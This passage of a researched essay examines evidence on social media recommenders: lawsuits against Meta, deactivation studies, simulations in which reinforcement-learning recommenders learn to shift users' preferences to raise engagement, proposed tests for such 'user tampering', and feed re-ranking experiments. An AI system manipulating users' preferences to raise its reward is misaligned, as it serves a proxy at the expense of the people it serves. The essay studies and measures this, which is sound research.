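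Meta took part in a better study that same autumn. Several of its researchers co-wrote the resulting 2025 paper by Allcott and colleagues, and Meta had no power to block publication. The result points in the same direction as Mercury's, so people probably do feel somewhat better after leaving Facebook. The plaintiffs' complaint about secrecy may be justified even if the hidden effect was small. The quoted findings include no effect sizes or ages, so they can't show how much Facebook harms anyone, or whether it harms teenagers in particular.

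### Verdicts and settlements

Courts are now hearing thousands of claims that social media companies designed addictive products that harmed young people. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who began using their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

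In August Meta settled with 47 US states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement also covers the District of Columbia and some territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Meta guaranteed $12.1 billion and will pay the rest only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar measures (Gioino, *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, 2026).

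Another Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two teenagers, began in October but never reached opening statements. TikTok and YouTube had settled weeks earlier, Meta settled at the end of the month, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

A verdict like the one in March means a jury thought it more likely than not that the companies' conduct contributed substantially to one person's harm. That is a serious finding, but it isn't an estimate of the average effect on users, and the jury couldn't observe how the plaintiff would have fared as a child without Instagram. The law professor Gregory Dickinson told Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, that plaintiffs have difficulty showing that a specific feature caused harm, although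 juries may not be receptive to such a subtle defence.

Settlements are even weaker evidence about causes, since they include no admission of liability. Before the trial, Bansal (2026) explained in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* that the states' case rested on consumer protection and children's privacy law. A state can win a consumer protection case by showing that a company misled the public, without proving how much its product hurt anyone. Meta also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the science. It had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts considered unlikely or impossible. If that figure were accurate, $17 billion would be a fair price for avoiding a 1.2% chance of such a loss.

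The terms of the states' settlement mostly concern parts of the product other than ranking. The Associated Press lists a daily time limit for children, pauses, no push notifications during school hours, limits on like counts, age checks and stronger parental controls. Content controls would restrict some of what a child's feed can contain, but none of the listed terms replaces predicted engagement as the basis for ranking the rest.

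### How much of the effect comes from ranking

People who leave Facebook give up their friends' news, the advertisements, the notifications and the arguments along with the ranked feed. An improvement in their mood could come from losing any of these.

Facebook may have worsened students' mental health before it had a news feed, which is some evidence that ranking is not the whole explanation. Facebook opened to different US colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this to compare students who had access with students who did not yet have it. Allcott and colleagues summarize the result as a decline of 0.085 SD in mental health. Facebook was then little more than a directory of profiles, and they note that it had no news feed.

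The deactivation experiments could also miss harm from ranking. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. If engagement ranking lowers mood equally on Instagram and TikTok, someone who switches from Instagram to TikTok would still suffer the same harm, so the experiment would not detect the harm from Instagram's ranking.

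An internal Instagram analysis from March 2021 linked feeling worse about one's body to posts about fashion, beauty and relationships, and to pop stars who emphasize their bodies. These topics made up about a quarter of what users saw and a third of what teenage girls saw. Popular accounts seemed to matter more than friends, and girls saw five posts from popular accounts for every post by a friend. Another internal note warned that users who looked for content about eating disorders would see more of it over time.

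This looks consistent with the selection claim, with the user's considered interest as the target, but the analysis had no comparison feed. Many girls choose to follow pop stars, so a chronological feed might contain just as many of the stars' posts. The difference between what holds a user's attention and what she would want on reflection is especially important when she has an eating disorder.

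Experiments that change only the ranking have not found an effect on well-being, either in Facebook's 2018 survey on Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) or in a study where users of X switched feeds. The X study was probably too small to detect effects as small as those of leaving Facebook. Detecting an effect of that size, 0.06 standard deviations, requires about 4,400 people in each group. If ranking accounts for a quarter of that effect, the number rises to about 70,000. Few academics could recruit that many people, but a large platform could run the experiment at any time.

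## Whether recommenders change what users want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms change their users. He considers an algorithm that maximizes click-through, the chance that a user clicks on an item it shows. He writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to look for items the user likes. He says people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

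If Russell is right, this kind of misspecification is especially troubling, because the system raises the proxy by changing what the user wants, which is the target it should serve. Surveys might not reveal the problem, because a user whose tastes have changed to suit the feed may sincerely say that the feed is good.

### The dispute over Russell's claim

In the 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (posting as zdgroff) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing ones did. He thought people were hard to change, so he expected any gain from making them more predictable to be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from showing them what they already like. He also distinguished preferences from information, since someone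 who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its next ten videos without any change in what they want.

A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and they may become more extreme as a side effect. Another commenter, nora, thought Russell's argument held if preferences are malleable in the right way and algorithms are strong enough to detect it, and considered both likely. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that news channels seem to change their viewers' politics without any algorithm, so an algorithm that sends people to such channels could do so too. Nobody in the thread offered measurements of any of these effects.

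*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 essay by Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, led to a similar exchange. Vendrov and Nixon blamed recommenders for political radicalization, damaged relationships and reduced cognitive capacity. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, checked the four sources they linked to. Two were news articles, one was a study of what people believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about phones. Shah was unsure whether recommenders were a major problem. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", although they said their main argument did not depend on it.

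The evidence on some harms has improved since then, but people on both sides of this dispute often argue about different things. Russell's claim combines four statements:

1. Users' preferences change while they use a platform.
2. The recommender causes some of that change.
3. The change makes users easier to predict or engage.
4. Training selected the recommender's behaviour because of that change.

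The claim that recommenders change users requires only the first three, and reallyeli's explanation is compatible with all of them. Russell's claim also requires the fourth, which matters for predicting what better algorithms will do. A stronger optimizer should get better at changing users if training selects for the change, but it won't necessarily change them more if the change is a side effect of seeing popular content.

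### Next clicks and later clicks

Training can select for changes in users only if their later behaviour counts towards the score of an earlier recommendation. In an invented example, a recommender shows a user two videos in a row, each either calm or outraged. The user clicks on calm videos with probability 0.30 and on outraged ones with probability 0.20. Seeing an outraged video first gives the user a taste for them, which raises the probability of clicking on a second one to 0.50.

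| First video | Expected clicks on it | Expected clicks on the best second video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Outraged | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

If engineers train the recommender only on the next click, it will choose the calm video, because 0.30 is more than 0.20. Such a system is called short-horizon or myopic. If they train it on total clicks, it will choose the outraged video and sacrifice 0.10 clicks now for 0.20 later. Engineers often give later rewards less weight. If a click at the second step counts for a fraction γ of a click at the first, the outraged video wins when

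0.20 + 0.50γ > 0.30 + 0.30γ,

which is true when γ is above 0.5.

If the user instead clicks on outraged videos with probability 0.35 from the start, the myopic recommender will also choose an outraged video, and the user's tastes will change just as much. An observer who saw only the feed and the user could not tell which kind of training had produced the feed. This is a simple example of reallyeli's explanation.

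The example also shows that the word "predictable" is imprecise. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but worthless to a platform that optimizes for clicks. Long-horizon training favors users for whom the system can easily find something to click on. Extreme users may fit that description, but so may users with a strong interest in an ordinary hobby such as cake decorating.

Freitas-Groff questions the size of the effect, and 30 percentage points from one video is absurdly large. If each outraged video instead raised the probability of a click on the next one by one percentage point, starting from 0.20, a recommender that showed only outraged videos would do worse than one that showed only calm ones until the 21st video, when it would break even. It would then do better for as long as the effect continued. People can see hundreds of posts a day, so even a small effect could soon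 favor showing outraged videos if it lasted and accumulated.

Platforms also have enough users to detect small effects despite noise. Distinguishing a click rate of 20% from one of 21% takes about 25,000 users in each group, and platforms have far more. Working out which of the hundreds of posts a user saw last month caused a click today is much harder. That difficulty is probably the best reason to doubt that the recommenders of 2019 had learned to change people deliberately, in Russell's sense.

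Russell's example illustrates the technical condition poorly, because a system that maximizes the probability of the next click benefits least from changing what users want. His argument applies much better to systems that companies train to maximize use over weeks or months.

### Three simulations

Researchers have used simulations to test whether recommenders trained by ordinary methods learn to change users when doing so increases their reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that making each learner myopic may not be enough to prevent this.

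Krueger and colleagues began with a simple test. At each step, a learner chooses between two actions, one of which brings 0.5 more reward immediately but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. A myopic learner should always choose the immediate reward, and ordinary myopic learners nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, many learners passed up the immediate reward. No learner was optimizing for future reward, but those that happened to pass up the immediate reward earned more overall and so were copied.

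Their second simulation modeled a news recommender that predicts which type of article a user will click on. It assumes that showing an article always increases the user's interest in that topic, and that users visit more often when the top article interests them. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the audience. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore came from a change in who visited, which can make an audience more predictable even if nobody's interests change. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, which fits the idea that stronger optimizers are more likely to find the strategy of shifting their audience.

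A/B testing on platforms is a little like population-based training. Each ranking formula may predict only immediate reactions, but the company keeps the formulas whose users are most active weeks later. Users usually stay in one group throughout a test, so if a formula changes its users in ways that make them more active, that activity counts in its favor. The selection is weak, since most tests are short and compare only a few versions, but a platform still can't rule out an incentive to change users just by showing that its model is myopic.

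Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy in which learners keep swapping environments, so that none benefits from changes it made earlier. For a platform, this would mean frequently reassigning users to different versions of the recommender. The remedy worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared myopic training with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over a whole sequence. Their simulated users partly choose their own preferences, moving towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy while still caring about what they like now. The simulation also assumes that users with certain tastes choose less randomly, which makes them easier to engage. All users start with similar tastes, away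 from the ones that make users easier to engage.

Reinforcement learning moved nearly all users' preferences to the same point. The table gives the average total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences: their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Training | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
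|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows what a platform would call engagement, which was 31% higher with reinforcement learning than with myopic training. Judged by users' original preferences, the reinforcement learning recommendations had a value slightly below zero. The myopic recommender also shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less, so a short horizon reduced the problem without eliminating it.

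Carroll and colleagues' penalty lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that they call slight but a company would notice. It is also not obvious that a platform should keep people close to their original tastes, since people often want to acquire new ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and treat random recommendations as only a rough substitute for having no recommender.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) models a recommender that shows each user 30 political posts, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that seeing posts from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side. They based this assumption on experiments in which exposure to the opposing side increased polarization.

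They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. It then showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they liked, because nothing it showed them would change their tastes.

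A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a fairly harmless one was nearly as good. But it also suggests that, in this model, a platform could forbid the manipulative strategy and lose little reward.

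All three simulations assume that recommendations change users and that some of these changes improve the recommender's score. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and Krueger and colleagues say that users' interests shift in their news simulation "by construction". The results are good evidence that standard training methods can find and use such changes when they are available, but they can't show that recommendations change real users in ways that improve the score.

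*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a paper by Facebook researchers, studies how users' tastes might narrow (summarized in Facebook, 2021). In its model, users drift towards whatever the system recommends, and the system adapts to their new behaviour. Items that a user liked at first become ever more likely to appear, and other items less likely. This loop can increase engagement even though the system does not account for how its recommendations change users' later preferences. The researchers ran simulations with both real and synthetic data, but they assumed the drift rather than observing it.

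### Which platforms train on later behaviour

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the clearest public account of long-horizon training on a large platform is still Facebook's description of its Horizon system. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains how Facebook used the system to decide which phone notifications to send. The previous system used a weighted sum of predicted clicks and interactions, much like a feed's value model, and missed effects that appeared long after the notification.

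The new system uses a deep Q-network, a neural network version of Q-learning. It estimates the long-run reward of sending a notification and of not sending it, and sends the notification only if the difference is large enough. Users' interactions and activity on Facebook add to the reward, while each notification sent reduces it. Gauci and colleagues report a "significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions" for some types of notification, but give no figures.

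In the 2021 thread, the commenter Flodorner became more concerned after reading about Horizon, because such a system would have at least a theoretical incentive to change users' preferences if its data about users reflected those preferences. Flodorner also noted that a myopic system might have done equally well. However, Horizon could only send or withhold a notification, which may build a habit of opening Facebook but offers few ways to change someone's politics.

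Recommenders of posts and videos have more opportunity to change what users want. Carroll and colleagues list YouTube and Meta among the companies that led work on reinforcement learning for recommendation, and say it significantly improved performance in real use. They don't say how much of any feed reinforcement learning controls. In the exchange over Vendrov and Nixon's essay, one of the two said that "a small, but increasing fraction" of recommenders used it.

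More recent work at Pinterest, a site for saving images and ideas, suggests that planning over long periods remains difficult. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that the researchers knew of no reinforcement learning method that targeted return visits at Pinterest's scale while identifying which recommendations caused them. The researchers instead predict whether a user will save an item and come back to it later, and rank items higher when this is more likely. A second Pinterest paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), combines several such signals on the grounds that no single signal fully captures long-term value.

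These systems are simpler than reinforcement learning, but they still credit a recommendation with what the user does later. In the two-step example, an ordinary prediction model trained on total clicks would give the outraged video 0.70 and the calm one 0.60, so it would favour the video that changes the user. Any training signal that includes later behaviour can have this effect. Pinterest's signal is probably among the more harmless ones, since people who return to a saved recipe are mostly doing what they planned to do.

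By contrast, the ranking formula X documented in 2026 is short-horizon, because all fifteen of its predictions are about reactions to the post itself. The public record indicates that long-horizon recommenders exist but does not show that they run most feeds. Companies publish selectively, so a platform could be using one without saying so.

### What is known about real users

Preferences almost certainly change, and Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which recommendations or search results influenced them. The best evidence that a deployed feed can cause lasting change is the shift in political opinions and follows in the 2023 experiment on X. Opinions and follows are not quite preferences, though, and the Meta experiments and most of the YouTube audits found little sign of a push towards extremes.

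The X experiment can't show whether the change also makes users easier to engage. People who switched to the ranked feed were still using it when the researchers measured their engagement, so they may have clicked more only because it showed them more clickable posts.

Freitas-Groff proposed an experiment that would avoid this problem. Researchers would give one group a recommender and the other group none, then place both in the same environment and check whether the first group had become more predictable. Google used almost the same design to measure what users learn from seeing extra ads. A platform that has kept some users on a chronological feed for years, as Twitter did, could show them and users of the ranked feed an identical feed for a week, then train a fresh prediction model on equal amounts of data from each group. If the model predicted the ranked-feed users no better than the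 others, that would count against Russell's claim. No platform has published such a comparison.

Studies of real user logs provide only indirect evidence. A 2014 study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota, found that users saw slightly less varied films over time. But the decline was smaller among people who followed the recommendations than among those who didn't. One would expect the opposite if the recommender were narrowing their tastes. MovieLens is also non-commercial, so its operators have less reason than a company to make users predictable.

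*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023), the main study of a commercial system, examined Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. It used a measure called barrier to exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury introduced in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019). The measure is meant to capture how much effort users must make before a system detects that their preferences have changed.

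The calculation starts with a user's ratings in a category such as thrillers, weighted by how well each book fits the category. A rolling average of these scores, plus or minus two standard deviations, defines the user's normal range. When the user's scores go from above the range to below it, the barrier is the sum of the scores in between. The barrier is low for someone who stops liking thrillers abruptly and high for someone who keeps rating them moderately for a long time.

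After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the average barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades. The trend is far too strong to be chance, but there are several reasons not to blame the recommender for it:

- The analysis covers about 50,000 of some 15 million users, or roughly 0.3%. A user had to have rated more than 20 books and then crossed from one side of the normal range to the other. Anyone so thoroughly locked in that their ratings never crossed it is missing, as is anyone who buys books without rating them.
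- Amazon's recommender probably relies mostly on purchases and browsing, so the effort to change a pattern of ratings may differ greatly from the effort to change one's recommendations.
- The early years contain very few cases, which gives those cases a large influence on the trend.
- There is no comparison group. The number of books on sale, the kind of people who write reviews and their reasons for writing them could all have changed over twenty years.

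Rystrøm concludes that the study provides no "smoking gun". Even a perfect measure of this kind would show only that changing one's mind had become harder, not that Amazon's training had selected for that effect.

### How to test what training selects for

In the 2021 thread, reallyeli suggested asking whether training would still select a model that showed people as much extreme content if that content did not make their views more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

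Kasirzadeh and Evans formalize this test. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. In the two-step example where outraged videos start at 0.20, the long-horizon recommender meets the definition because fixing the user's tastes changes its first choice from outraged to calm. If outraged videos start at 0.35, it chooses them whether or not the user's tastes are fixed, so it does not meet the definition. The definition does not depend on intention, so applying it does not require deciding whether a ranking model can have intentions.

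A platform cannot hold real users' tastes fixed while it trains a recommender, but it could approximate this with models of its users. It would show some users partly random recommendations for several months to estimate how each kind of item affects what they click on later. It would then use these data to build two models, one in which recommendations can change tastes and one in which tastes develop as they would under random recommendations. Everything else that happens later, such as users returning because they had a good session, would be the same in both models.

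The platform would then train the same recommender on each model, with the same reward. Because two training runs can differ by chance, it would have to repeat each run several times. If the recommendations differed no more between the two models than between repeated runs on the same one, training would not be selecting for changed tastes, at least as far as the models could represent them. If they differed more, the platform could give each version to a random group of users for some months, then switch everyone to the same feed and compare the groups' tastes and how easily they engage. A difference there too would strongly support Russell's claim on that platform.

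The hardest part of testing whether recommenders change what users want would be deciding what counts as a taste. If a user discovers a channel and keeps watching it, one model might treat this as learning that the channel exists and another as a new preference, and the result would depend on that choice. Evidence that a recommender changes preferences also wouldn't prove harm. A music service that introduces people to jazz because jazz fans stay subscribed for longer could change what its users want, and many of them would be grateful.

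Only a company that trains its recommender on later behaviour could run the full experiment, so Meta, YouTube and Pinterest are the obvious candidates. Outside academics could design it and analyse the results, as they did with Meta in 2020, but they would need access to the training process as well as the feed. A university with willing users and its own recommender, such as MovieLens, could run a smaller version. This would show whether training can select for changes in real people, which the simulations had to assume, but not whether any large platform's training has done so. Researchers could also use the design to study language models that learn to manipulate users, which are far easier for them to retrain.

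## Experiments that correct or replace the engagement objective

Some of the repairs described so far only changed the mix of engagement signals. YouTube added watch time to clicks in 2012, and Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction to zero in 2020. Platforms can also measure the user's target more directly, by asking people about individual posts, or score posts for something society cares about, such as hostility. Both platforms and academics have run experiments on live feeds to test the repair claim, which implies that such additions help.

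### Turning a few answers into a score for every post

Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used item-level surveys, which ask about single posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, however, describes the use of these surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive".

Survey answers are scarce. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. A platform therefore trains a model on the answers it has and uses it to predict everyone else's.

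Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses surveys to rank short videos. Facebook asks some viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It reweights the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied, then converts them to yes or no. It trains a small model to predict a "yes", largely from the engagement predictions that the main ranking model already makes, and adds this prediction to the value model as another term. In effect, the survey helps set the weights on engagement. If people who watch a certain kind of video to the end usually say it doesn't interest them, the model can learn to give less weight to completed views of such videos.

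Researchers at Meta used a different formula for a question about whether the user would come back for more posts like this one (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*). If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, then

final score = base score + α, if p > 0.76

final score = base score − β × (0.38 − p), if p < 0.38

and the score stays the same in between. The researchers chose the cut-offs so that about 80% of boosted videos and 60% of demoted ones would deserve it. Leaving aside neutral answers, roughly two in five demoted videos were therefore ones the user would have wanted more of.

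Errors like these are common. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. If both follow a bell curve, the 10% of posts with the highest predicted answers have real answers that average only 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect. The predictions are somewhat better than this suggests, because people's answers contain noise that no model could predict. Several platforms also found that a model's accuracy varied between topics, such as cats and politics.

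The wording of the question also matters. Workshop participants had often found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from a question about whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, nearly everyone chooses 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is so easy a standard to meet that it hardly separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this in 2018 by offering one negative option and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

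The choice of survey question can also determine whose target the proxy serves. Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether a user's answer to one question about one video helps predict whether they will return the next day. A question about returning raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, while a "worth your time" question and one about interests made no significant difference. A company that wants retention therefore has reason to prefer the question about returning. But someone who regrets their habit could truthfully answer "very likely", so the question may bring the proxy closer to the company's target without bringing it closer to the user's.

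### Controls that few people touch

User controls, such as "see less like this", also let people state what they want. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts, partly because people tend to leave default settings unchanged. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. One platform increased the use of its controls by as much as ten times by making them easier to find and prompting people to use them.

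User controls can reveal preferences that likes miss. Meta noticed that some users like a post and then ask to see less of the same. Such negative feedback is rare. On Facebook in 2022, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. As with surveys, Facebook addressed this by training a model to predict who would dislike a post, using signals such as clicks on the X in the post's corner, and gave the prediction weight in ranking.

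Anyone can use controls for reporting or dismissing posts, including people with an agenda. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported and dismissed posts to help their own account or cause. Some platforms now limit how much any user's reports count, or give users trust scores. A random survey is harder to manipulate in this way because nobody can volunteer for it.

### What changed in the companies' tests

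The first two results below come from leaked Facebook documents that Cunningham and colleagues summarize. The others come from Meta, Bakhshi and colleagues, and Li and colleagues.

| Prediction added to ranking | Length of test | Answers the model was trained to predict | Other measures | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Worth your time", political posts on Facebook, 2020 | 15 days | Not given | Views of misinformation −12% | Not given |
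| Dislike, Facebook, 2022 | Not given | Not given | "Worth your time" +3.3%; "helps to understand political issues" +3.9%; "leads to useful political discussions" +4.3%; viral inflammatory content −8 to −10% | Not given |
| Interest match, Facebook Reels, published 2026 | Not given | High ratings +5.4%; low ratings −6.84% | Rule-breaking content −0.34% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Intent to return, a large video feed, published 2026 | 14 days | Not given | Reported content −1.36%; "not interested" clicks −2.6% | Sessions per user +0.03% |
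| Satisfaction, two Kuaishou feeds, published 2026 | 7 days | "Satisfied" +0.5% and +0.9%; "dissatisfied" −1.1% and −0.7% | Not given | Watch time about +0.5%; seven-day retention measure +0.04% |

Better answers to the question a model was trained on are weak evidence for the repair claim. The dislike model provides stronger evidence because Facebook trained it on one kind of feedback and users then gave better answers to separate survey questions. The gains are small, though. An increase of 3.3% would raise the share of posts people consider worth their time from, for example, 60% to about 62%.

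The 12% fall in misinformation is also a good sign, since using a question about users' own time improved an outcome that matters to society. In the test of intent to return, the fall in "not interested" clicks is not fully independent evidence, because negative feedback was one of the model's inputs and the system partly learned to avoid whatever people complain about.

No test that reported engagement showed a decline. Perhaps the old formulas were so far from ideal that changing them could benefit both users and the company. But companies mostly publish their successes, and a test of one or two weeks is too short to judge a change in quality. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that item-level surveys help retention. Bakhshi and colleagues have since supplied some, but it is slight, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain in sessions of 0.004% to 0.056%.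 The much larger rise in engagement on Reels was reported without a confidence interval or the length of the test.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Researchers who can't change a platform's ranking algorithm can still change the feed that volunteers see in their browsers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed, and a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

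The ten-day study consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. Both began with three days of unchanged feeds. The first experiment, with 727 participants, then moved hostile posts far down the feed for about half of them. The second, with 529 participants, added hostile posts to the feeds of those outside the control group. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

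| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Each interval for warmth almost reaches zero, so either result alone would be fragile. Together they are more convincing, because two separate experiments found effects of similar size in opposite directions. Also, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

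The earlier Facebook experiments found no change in feelings about the other party, but they altered the order or sources of posts, which is a much less targeted approach. Politics also took up more of the feed in this study. About 32% of the posts participants saw were political and 10.6% were hostile, whereas politics made up 6.9% of the median user's feed in the Facebook study of like-minded sources.

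Removing hostile posts seems to reduce engagement slightly. The preprint reports no significant change. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts. They liked or shared a slightly higher proportion of the posts they saw.

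It is less clear whether engagement ranking is responsible for the hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore promote hostile posts only because it promotes political posts in general. The experiment shows that a platform can reduce a harm by adding a term for it to the ranking objective, whatever caused the harmful posts to appear in the feed.

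### Five alternatives over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, chose three ranking algorithms through a competition and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to the platforms' usual ranking, from around the autumn of 2024 until early 2025. The algorithms did the following:

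- *Uprank Bridging* promoted posts and comments that classifiers scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also demoted insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
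- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

Averaged over all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

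An effect this small needs caution. The researchers planned ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for that many would require a P value below 0.005, but they report one below 0.05. The result is supported by the fact that all five algorithms moved polarization in the same direction, and by an effect size close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect might be larger if the changes also reached phones.

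The measure of polarization also has a weakness as a target, because an algorithm could score well by making people dislike both parties equally. Participants felt warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own, and both changes reduce the measured gap.

Users' experiences worsened by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that covers things like learning something useful or seeing something bad for the world. *Add News* had one of the two largest reductions in polarization (−0.044) but also the largest reported drop in experience (−0.068), so it seems to have served society's goals better than users' goals. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization almost as much (−0.042) without significantly worsening users' experiences, so the two goals don't have to conflict.

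The effect on time spent varied by platform. People used Facebook for 0.37 minutes less a day and Reddit for 0.20 minutes less, but X for 0.32 minutes more. On X, a feed that was better for society by one measure also slightly increased time spent. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best available, even for its own business.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports a third experiment, in which 2,000 US partisans used one of three feeds on Bluesky for eight weeks in 2024. One was an engagement-based feed that the researchers had built, one was chronological, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users. The third feed reduced moralized and emotional posts about political groups and gave people a more accurate idea of how others think political discussion should be conducted.

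### Ranking by agreement across divides

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that people who usually disagree both like. Suppose 80% of the people who rate two notes lean left and 20% lean right:

| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Approval among all raters | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A simple vote puts A first because the left has more raters. Giving each side equal weight puts B first. Twitter's Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, uses a version of this idea to decide which notes to attach to misleading posts. It doesn't ask people for their politics. Instead, it infers from their ratings the axis that most divides them, and roughly models each rating as

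rating = general helpfulness of the note + (rater's position × note's position).

The second term accounts for partisan approval. A note needs a high first term to be shown, so partisan votes alone don't help it much.

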